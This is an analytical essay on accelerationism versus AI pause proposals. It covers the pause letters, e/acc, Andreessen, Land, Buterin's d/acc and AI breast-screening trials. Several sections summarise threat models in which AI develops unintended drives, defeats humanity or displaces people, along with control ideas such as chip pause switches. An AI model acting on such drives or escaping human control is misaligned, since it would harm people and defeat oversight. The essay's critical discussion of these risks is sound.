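# Accelerationism as a Reply to Warnings of AI Catastrophe: Markets, Obstacles and the Cost of Delay

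## Calls to pause AI and the reaction against them

Accelerationism is the view that technology, above all artificial intelligence, should develop faster, and that governments should remove the restraints on it. Its main opponents in the AI debate are pause advocates, who want companies to halt or slow work on the most capable systems until someone can make them safe. Both camps expect AI to change the world a great deal, but they disagree about whether building it too fast or too slowly would be the worse mistake.

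Several terms recur in this dispute. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as newer ones overtake it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, including in situations its developers never trained it for. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

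### What pause advocates ask for

The best-known demand for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. The demand did not affect existing products, because training is the stage at which a developer builds up a model's abilities by running it over huge amounts of data. The text said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

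The signatories objected mainly to a race among laboratories to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They did not think unelected technology executives should decide how much risk everyone else bears. The harms they listed range from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control over civilisation. They proposed that laboratories and outside experts spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, with independent auditing. The letter's footnotes give four precedents: human cloning, the editing of inheritable human genes, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics.

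The open letter calling for a pause is dated 22 March 2023, though the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Elon Musk also signed, and the count eventually reached 31,810. The laboratories carried on regardless, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled. Yet in May 2023 leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement, from the Center for AI Safety, warning of a risk of extinction from AI. Supporters and opponents of a pause have been irritated ever since that companies warn about a product while racing to build it.

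In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a much more severe demand in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the argument. Developers do not design a modern AI system piece by piece. They start with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, and an automated process adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good. Nobody can read the system's aims from these numbers. Worse, the process rewards outward behaviour and shapes inner drives only indirectly. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet without providing energy. Similarly, an AI that has learned to win human approval might, given enough power, find an equally strange substitute for human flourishing.

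Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land. They think humanity would lose a conflict, since an AI could copy itself instantly, think faster and work without rest. They compare their confidence to predicting that a strong chess program will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play. The argument depends mainly on the step from "training shapes drives indirectly" to "the drives will almost certainly be wrong". Someone who accepts the first claim but doubts the second can still favour caution, but has no reason to share the book's certainty.

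Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would count the book a success if it helped bring about an international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize", a remark that The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* took up. The book's website offers a version of such a treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

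| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports it in advance; a new international agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the agency's council grants an exception by a two-thirds vote |

Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. The drafters suggest exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored, declared facility. Sixteen H100s at their theoretical peak perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would need a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ban. The drafters call their numbers best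 guesses.

The third demand has the broadest support and the least detail. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It specifies no thresholds, agency or end date. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Writing for the institute, Hardin (2026) listed the first signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

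The signatories agreed on the statement's wording more than on a policy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while the actor Stephen Fry said there was no need to reach for superintelligence at all. The institute also released a national poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people can decline to endorse the status quo without opposing a race. The 64 percent figure is fairer, though it comes from a poll that the institute published alongside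 its own campaign.

People who argue about "a pause" are often arguing about different proposals, and an objection that is strong against the draft treaty may be weak against the 2023 letter. The letter would have delayed progress on the most advanced systems by at least six months. The 2025 statement could hold back one kind of AI for decades if scientists never agree, and the treaty would stop large training runs of nearly every kind.

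### How the reaction formed

The movement that now leads the opposition to pauses began in May 2022, ten months before the letter and about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and introduced it in a newsletter with three other pseudonymous users. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank AI catastrophe among their main concerns.

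Jezos later gave his own account of the beginnings in an online audio discussion, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said he had worked in physics, opened anonymous accounts and met a few others who talked about the meaning of life and where civilisation was heading. The group bonded, he recalled, over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on the "hallmonitor complex" of people who, in his view, seek to control everyone else's lives.

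They also resented their employers. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, describes founders who worked at large technology companies, found them bureaucratic and timid, and vented under pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos quit after three years, sold his car, moved in with his parents and took out a loan to start a company, spending $100,000 on chips. He believed that criticism of the industry had taught talented engineers to hate themselves, and he wanted an ideology with engineers and builders as its heroes.

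Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted on 10 July 2022, presents markets as an adaptive system that finds uses for a new technology better than any central authority could, and dismisses the alternative as "fear-mongering". It opposes regulation in general, with the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism as one example (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work).

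For most of a year, e/acc was a small online scene. Then ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, and the pause letter that followed gave e/acc a well-known opponent. Asparouhova thinks AI alone can't explain why e/acc spread, since many of the technologists who took up the label did not work on AI. She starts with the backlash of the 2010s, when rising rents in San Francisco, worries about social media and the 2016 election turned the public against an industry that was used to being admired. By 2023 some people in the industry had accepted the criticism, and AI researchers were calling for restraint before their technology had done any demonstrable harm. She argues that in earlier technological revolutions the builders were advocates and the doubts came from outside. Accelerationists were disheartened to see builders raising the doubts themselves.

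This account comes from a sympathetic writer, who calls e/acc an overdue corrective, and it relies on posts, podcasts and one informal Twitter poll, in which supporters split about evenly between left and right. But it fits the dates better than the idea that e/acc began as a response to the pause letter.

In 2023 the label "e/acc" spread through social media profiles. The investor Marc Andreessen, who published a manifesto that October, added it to his, as did Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In September the Irish Times treated it as the latest obscure philosophy of a wealthy elite, and pointed out that a technology billionaire's utopia may look different to a worker whom AI has replaced. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, credits that episode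 with bringing the phrase into the mainstream. She regards both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as thin philosophical cover for what the industry wanted to do anyway.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos, against his will, as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices and confirmed the match. The magazine defended the disclosure as in the public interest. Verdon posted a photograph under his own name the next day.

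The founders' slogans make their dismissal of the danger itself sound clearer than it was. Bayeslord wrote that he never again wanted to read that e/acc opposes work on alignment, which he regarded as valuable "reliability engineering". But Émile Torres's Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Verdon as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". The two views are compatible if alignment is only a matter of ordinary product quality, which pause advocates deny.

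### Doomers, decels and the other accelerationism

Accelerationists call people who expect catastrophe from AI "doomers", and people who want to slow technology down "decels", short for decelerationists. Both are opponents' labels, and both lump together people who disagree. "Doomer" covers both Yudkowsky and Bengio, for example. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions. Bengio signed the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but at the launch of the 2025 statement he spoke of what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The investor Joe Lonsdale, an admirer of Verdon, presents e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements", which adds people who want less economic activity altogether. Many signatories of the 2025 statement do not want this. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, for example, called for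 the rapid development of powerful AI tools to cure diseases. Accelerationists also use the phrase "doom narrative" for the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. The phrase implies that the claim is a story before anyone has examined it.

The term "accelerationism" can cause confusion because white supremacists have used it since the late 2010s for a strategy of speeding up the collapse of society through terrorism and sabotage, in order to build ethnically white states. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 gave a section of his manifesto to this strategy. Several analysts think the far right picked up the term by way of the philosopher Nick Land, whom e/acc's founders also cite, but the connection seems to go little further. While the militants want modern civilisation to fall, the technological accelerationists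 want it to grow without limit through markets and engineering.

### The dispute by late 2026

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, several technology executives and investors welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation. At least one of them, Zynga founder Mark Pincus, invoked effective accelerationism by name. Pressure to slow down has also grown inside AI companies. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The term now used is "pacing", which means controlling the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it.

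## What accelerationists argue, and how their versions differ

Accelerationists mostly publish manifestos, posts and podcasts, and they rarely set out their case step by step. Most of them nevertheless rely on some or all of the same six premises:

1. Technology solves the problems people have now, such as disease and poverty.
2. Markets steer technology to its best uses and spread it more widely than any planner could.
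3. Rules, and the caution behind them, are the main obstacle.
4. Delay therefore costs lives.
5. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are too weak to outweigh that cost.
6. Slowing AI down would fail or make things worse.

They conclude that governments should remove the obstacles and let development run as fast as markets allow.

A simple inequality helps to show how the premises fit together. Call the loss from an AI catastrophe L, the amount by which a pause would lower its probability Δp, and the cost of the delay C. A pause is worthwhile if

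Δp × L > C

Premises 1 to 4 make C large. Premise 5 keeps Δp small, because a pause can't do much to reduce a danger that is already very small. Premise 6 also keeps Δp small, or makes it negative, because the pause would not hold or a worse developer would take the lead. People who fear AI can therefore oppose a pause if they accept premise 6. Accelerationists also disagree about L, since some do not regard the end of humanity as a loss.

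### Andreessen's two essays

The investor Marc Andreessen states all six premises in two essays. *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023, replies to five common fears about AI. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that October, extends the case to technology in general.

Andreessen's evidence that technology solves problems (premise 1) is mostly a list of problems paired with the inventions that solved them. He pairs starvation with the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops to poor countries, darkness with electric light, and pandemics with vaccines. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology caused, and he calls AI a "universal problem solver". But he picked these examples because the inventions worked, so they support only the modest claim that technology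 has solved many problems, which few pause advocates would dispute.

For markets (premise 2), Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers, that prices convey it, and that a central planner never has enough of it. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to everyone else. In the a16z essay, he argues that the benefits spread because the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper models.

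Andreessen blames several things for holding technology back (premise 3), including bureaucracy, monopolies and above all the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about serious harm justifies restraint. He thinks it stopped the West from building nuclear power on a large scale. He explains bad rules with a theory economists call "Baptists and Bootleggers". During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists wanted alcohol banned on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban so they could profit from illegal sales. In AI, according to Andreessen, sincere campaigners provide cover for companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. He would rely on existing criminal law and ban new harmful uses as they appear, an approach close to what supporters call permissionless innovation.

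He devotes only a few lines to the lives lost to delay (premise 4). He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so slowing it down lets people die, which he calls a form of murder.

He spends much longer on the warnings of catastrophe (premise 5). He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It did not evolve to fight for survival, so it has no goals of its own, and he calls the fear that it will decide to kill people a "category error". He also calls the fear unscientific, because those who hold it do not say what evidence would refute it. These two objections are hard to reconcile. Andreessen says AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, but if nobody can test whether it will turn on people, he can't know that it won't.

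He also questions the motives of the people who give the warnings, comparing them to an apocalypse cult and noting that some are paid to worry about AI. But he admits that attacking motives is not enough and that a moral panic may contain a legitimate concern.

Andreessen's version of premise 6 has two parts. First, he argues that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source software, so only a world government that monitored every computer could stop its development. Second, he argues that China is developing AI as a tool for controlling its population, and he considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all. He wants the United States to win the race by developing and using AI as fast as possible.

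Of the five fears, he accepts only that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes prosecuting them and using AI to defend against hackers, terrorists and biological attacks. a16z was still promoting the position on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which he discusses the manifesto with the firm's co-founder.

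### Nick Land's techno-capital machine

The manifesto takes its central image from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and uses it for a loop between technology and markets, in which better technology lowers prices, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand pays for more technology.

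Land treats this loop as an autonomous process. People do the building and trading, but the process does not exist for their benefit and need not keep them well or even alive. In "Meltdown", an essay from the 1990s, he wrote that nothing human would make it out of the near future, and he did not mean this as a reason to stop. His version does not rely on premises about disease, poverty or lives lost to delay. It does not need supporters either, because an autonomous process goes ahead without them.

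Andreessen uses the same image of a machine but draws the opposite conclusion. The machine "works for us", he writes, and people will always be the masters of technology. He hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more. But he also defines accelerationism as the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technology, which is hard to reconcile with the image, because a machine that people have to propel is not autonomous in Land's sense. If the machine is autonomous, Andreessen needs some reason to think it will keep working for people, and the only one his manifesto offers is that wages and living standards have risen in the past. He lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with Beff Jezos and bayeslord, without mentioning the disagreement.

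### The argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, tried to ground accelerationism in the laws of nature. Beff Jezos and bayeslord start their 2022 notes from physicist Jeremy England's work on matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy. According to the notes, such matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more energy and release more of it as waste heat, a process called dissipative adaptation. Living things do this, and do more of it as they multiply, so Beff Jezos and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the same principle. They describe intelligence as a faster form of adaptation because it lets an organism spot useful patterns in its surroundings.

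Jezos and bayeslord then extend the notes' argument from biology to society, describing companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. They argue that capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation, an idea they credit to Land. They add that adaptation needs variety, citing a form of Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology in which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Regulation, in their view, reduces variety and so slows adaptation. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" by speeding the process up.

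*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, checks how much of this England's mathematics supports. England builds on a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the change produces in its surroundings, in units where Boltzmann's constant equals 1. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out into heat that can no longer do useful work. If friction stops a billiard ball that had two joules of energy, in a room at 20°C, ΔS is about 5 × 10²⁰, so nobody will ever see the table's heat gather and push the ball back.

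England extends the relation to compare two outcomes that could develop from the same starting point. Four things make an outcome more likely:

- It is closer to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings.
- It can more easily revert to the starting point.
- It dissipates more energy, on average, along the way.
- It dissipates similar amounts along all the paths that lead to it.

The e/acc argument uses only the average amount of dissipation, which the other factors in England's equation can outweigh. A living tree, for example, is further from equilibrium than rotting wood, and it gains little advantage from dissipation because sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on leaves or bare soil. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth but has no life. Scientists still have to study the local chemistry in detail to predict whether life will appear somewhere, and England's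 equation does little to shorten that work.

The step to the whole universe is weaker still. England's result applies to systems that receive usable energy from an outside source, and nobody knows of any such source for the universe. Entropy is also a poor guide to what the universe "wants". Nearly all the entropy in the observable universe is in its outer horizon and in black holes. Throwing a pile of nutrients into a black hole left behind by a star would produce more entropy than any number of bacteria could by feeding on them. The LessWrong essay, which is not peer-reviewed, accepts England's derivation and objects only to applying it where his assumptions fail, so a defender of e/acc would have to show that those assumptions hold.

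Jezos and bayeslord could reply that they want civilisation to turn energy into "utility", not just heat. That is a more attractive aim, but thermodynamics has no measure of utility. Somebody has to decide what counts as useful, and to whom, before anyone can base a recommendation on the physics.

Even if the universe really favours civilisations that use more energy, it does not follow that people ought to help. For most of history a large share of children died of natural causes, and nobody takes this as an argument against medicine. A reader who commented on the original notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body's nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but he has given no reason to let her die. To get from the physics to a duty, Jezos and bayeslord need the premise that people should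 promote whatever the universe favours, and they do not defend it.

It is also unclear why people would need to promote a tendency of the universe. If regulators can hold the tendency back, then people have a choice about it and need reasons for their choice.

The appeal to Fisher also does not work for a mistake that destroys everyone at once, which pause advocates fear advanced AI could be. Variety improves a population because its less successful members die out while others survive, as when a company goes bankrupt and its competitors stay in business.

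The notes also contain a more ordinary argument for premise 2, which does not rely on thermodynamics and withstands these objections. Planners use crude models of a chaotic society, their information is late and incomplete, and one corrupt office at the top can damage everything below it.

### d/acc: speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), which describes his feelings about techno-optimism as "warm, but nuanced". *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), by the scientist Michael Nielsen, quotes him as saying that the benefits of technology are massive and that even a decade of delay has an incredibly high cost. But Buterin thinks that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-maximizing companies will not find the right direction on their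 own. He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. Buterin (2025) gives a two-part test in *d/acc*, a follow-up written about a year later. A technology should shift the balance from attack towards defence, without giving more power to a central authority.

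Buterin thinks the two parts are connected. He argues that where people can easily defend themselves, they don't need a strong protector, and free societies do well. His favourite example is Switzerland. Where attack is easier, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by whoever is strongest.

| Area | Technologies d/acc would speed up |
|---|---|
| Biological | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, pocket air testers, open-source vaccines |
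| Physical | Solar power and batteries, which let a community manage without distant suppliers |
| Computer security | Secure hardware; formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its designers intended |
| Information | Prediction markets; Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts |

Buterin illustrates the biological part with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, so the virus spreads slowly. Within a day of scientists sequencing it, people can update their pocket testers to detect it. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together these measures reduce new infections per case to below one, and the outbreak dies out within two months without a lockdown.

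Buterin explains why d/acc combines defence, decentralisation and acceleration by asking what happens without each one. Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised e/acc, and in a world where attack is easy, it leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to a would-be protector who never gives up power. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge may be the danger; his example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

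Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They said that building defences might work over half a century, but superintelligence may be only a few years away, so someone also has to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin admitted that his first essay had no specific plan for slowing it, and he proposed two plans in 2025.

One is legal liability for the harm AI causes. He would start with users, add the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, and perhaps include the owners of any equipment an AI hacks into, which would give everyone a reason to secure their systems. He prefers liability to rules with fixed thresholds, which go out of date. A proposed California law, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

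The other plan, for use if liability is not enough, is a pause button built into industrial AI chips. Each chip would run only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would cover every chip in the world, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold them and cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin calls both plans stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the time to build defences. But he no longer holds the simple form of premise 6, because he thinks a short pause could work and might be worth having.

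Nielsen likes d/acc but doubts that anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones, because most have both uses. Many governments describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. A country can kill people in another country by withholding a vaccine, yet nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin accepts that the classification will be imperfect. It seems to work well enough for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons, but badly for AI. In the a16z essay, Andreessen presents AI's dual use as good news, because the capabilities that make it dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful for defence. A system that finds security holes for engineers to close also finds them for attackers.

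Somebody also has to choose which technologies to support, and pay for them. Safety is largely a public good: everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he asks how Buterin would change the market. Most of Buterin's 2025 answer concerns ways for large groups to distribute money without a central committee. One of them, quadratic funding, sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of all the donations to it and squaring the sum. Under the pure formula, a project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This rewards broad support, though Buterin concedes that it can turn into a popularity contest.

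In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of similar questions, and the final result gives the most weight to the mix of models whose answers best match the jurors'.

These schemes are better at finding things people like than at judging harm. When Buterin proposed letting donors to one Ethereum programme also pay to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups handle negative judgements badly, and that even democratic organisations often leave them to a central board. A group can fund air filters without making such judgements, but to decide whether to fund a technology with both helpful and harmful uses, it has to weigh the harms against the benefits.

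Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are technologies that could destroy civilisation and that anyone could make cheaply once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only protection is not to discover them, and d/acc has no method for preventing their discovery. Buterin's defences also rely on people having time to respond after a problem appears, as they did with past pollution, but there would be no such time if the first attack killed everyone.

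### If AI replaced humanity

Accelerationists differ most clearly over a case in which AI systems displace human beings completely and go on to build a richer and more intelligent civilisation across the galaxy. They disagree about whether this outcome counts as part of L in the inequality.

| Version | Premises it needs | Verdict on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Only that nobody can stop the process, a strong form of premise 6 | No objection |
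| e/acc, from physics | 2 and 3, plus a duty to follow the universe's tendency | Acceptable, if the successors are conscious |
| Andreessen | 1 to 5, with 6 as a further argument against a pause | A disaster, but one that can't happen |
| Buterin's d/acc | 1 and 4, with parts of 2, 3 and 6; rejects 5 | A disaster that could happen |

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. They do care whether the successors are conscious. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical discussion on LessWrong, defends Jezos on this point and says the real dispute is over his assurance that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning minds that are clever but feel nothing. Jezos and bayeslord claim that such minds would lose out to conscious ones in evolution,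 but they give no evidence. If they are wrong, e/acc could help fill the galaxy with machines and leave no conscious beings. Verdon's estimate that the risk of an existential catastrophe is close to zero is also less reassuring if he would not count a conscious successor as a catastrophe.

Andreessen can't give this answer, because he justifies acceleration by what it does for people, and a world without people would be a complete failure by his own standard. His argument therefore depends on premise 5 more than anyone else's does. If premise 5 is false, premise 6 can't justify acceleration. Being unable to stop a lethal technology is no reason to hurry towards it, and winning a race with China is pointless if the winner can't control what it has built. Someone who shares Andreessen's values but doubts that AI is harmless is much closer to Buterin's position.

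Buterin thinks competition would push humans aside even without a violent takeover, because a civilisation that let machines make the decisions would outperform one that insisted on human control. People might survive as something like pets. Nielsen is less sure, and notes that humans still compete with each other for the world chess championship even though computers play far better than any of them.

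To avoid this future, Buterin would build AI as a tool rather than an independent agent, and then connect it ever more closely to people, eventually through devices that link brains and computers. The result would be a superintelligence that is partly human. He counts this as survival because people would take part in each decision along the way. Nielsen suspects that the devices' makers would control everyone who depends on them, even if anyone could inspect the designs, since very few people have the skill or money to change them.

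## Whether faster deployment solves present problems

Many historical examples support Premise 1, that technology solves the problems people have now. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. Synthetic fertiliser helps feed about half the people alive today. Electricity brought lighting, refrigeration and machines that took over much of people's heaviest work.

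Leaded petrol and CFCs each solved an existing problem but also caused harm. In the 1920s engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors soon warned that it would poison people, but companies sold leaded petrol around the world for decades. General Motors also developed CFCs, around 1930. They seemed safer than the gases in earlier refrigerators, which were toxic or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica.

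These cases partly support Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve the problems technology causes. Manufacturers could give up CFCs because chemists found substitutes. But the engineers who chose lead already knew that alcohol would also stop knocking, and lead stayed in petrol for another half-century. It disappeared after governments acted. The United States began to cut it in the 1970s, and the lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters by the early 1990s. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned them. Both times, independent scientists measured the harm, governments made rules, and new technology made the rules affordable. That took about fifty years, and it worked because the harm was slow enough to measure and people could still reverse much of it.

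### Using a model and building a better one

Evidence that AI helps people nearly always comes from deployment, the use of existing systems. Pause advocates mainly want to slow development, the training of more capable ones. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter, for example, would not have affected existing products. For a pause on training, the cost of delay, C, therefore includes only the benefits that need a model nobody has built yet, not those of existing products.

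Deploying existing models and developing new ones are connected, since companies fund new models partly with revenue from old ones, and a long pause might discourage investment in both. Many accelerationists also oppose rules on deployment, and evidence about existing products is directly relevant to whether those rules are justified. But a screening program that finds cancers in Sweden is not a reason to train a larger language model unless the larger model would find more cancers or find them sooner.

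New technology can also arrive long before its benefits do. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. Better motors alone would not have eliminated most of that delay.

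### Breast screening, new drugs and driverless cars

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI is beneficial, because researchers have run randomised trials of both. The main screening trial is MASAI, in Sweden, whose final result appears in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious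 areas.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44 percent. A higher detection rate can be misleading, because screening also finds tumours that would never have made anyone ill. The panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the increase, since most of the additional cancers were invasive, though still small, and had not reached the lymph nodes.

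The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, helps to check this. These are cancers that screening did not catch and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 women in groups of this size. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12 percent reduction. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

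Gommers and colleagues did show that AI was not much worse, narrowly ruling out a rise of more than 20 percent, the limit they had set in advance. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 percent of cancers instead of 73.8 percent, while the share of healthy women it correctly cleared stayed at 98.5 percent. None of these results measures deaths. Still, a health service can screen the same number of women with far less work for radiologists and no sign of missing more cancers. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, the shortage is expected to get worse as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

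Faster AI development would have done little to bring this result forward. The women were screened in 2021 and 2022, the researchers then waited two years for interval cancers to appear, and The Lancet published the analysis in January 2026. Newer versions of the program have also brought limited gains. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared MASAI's version with a later one on past mammograms. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share was 44.5 percent with the new version and 45.0 percent with the old. Several competing programs have reached about the same overall accuracy, so the study raises the possibility that accuracy has plateaued. The remaining problem may be how best to combine the program with radiologists.

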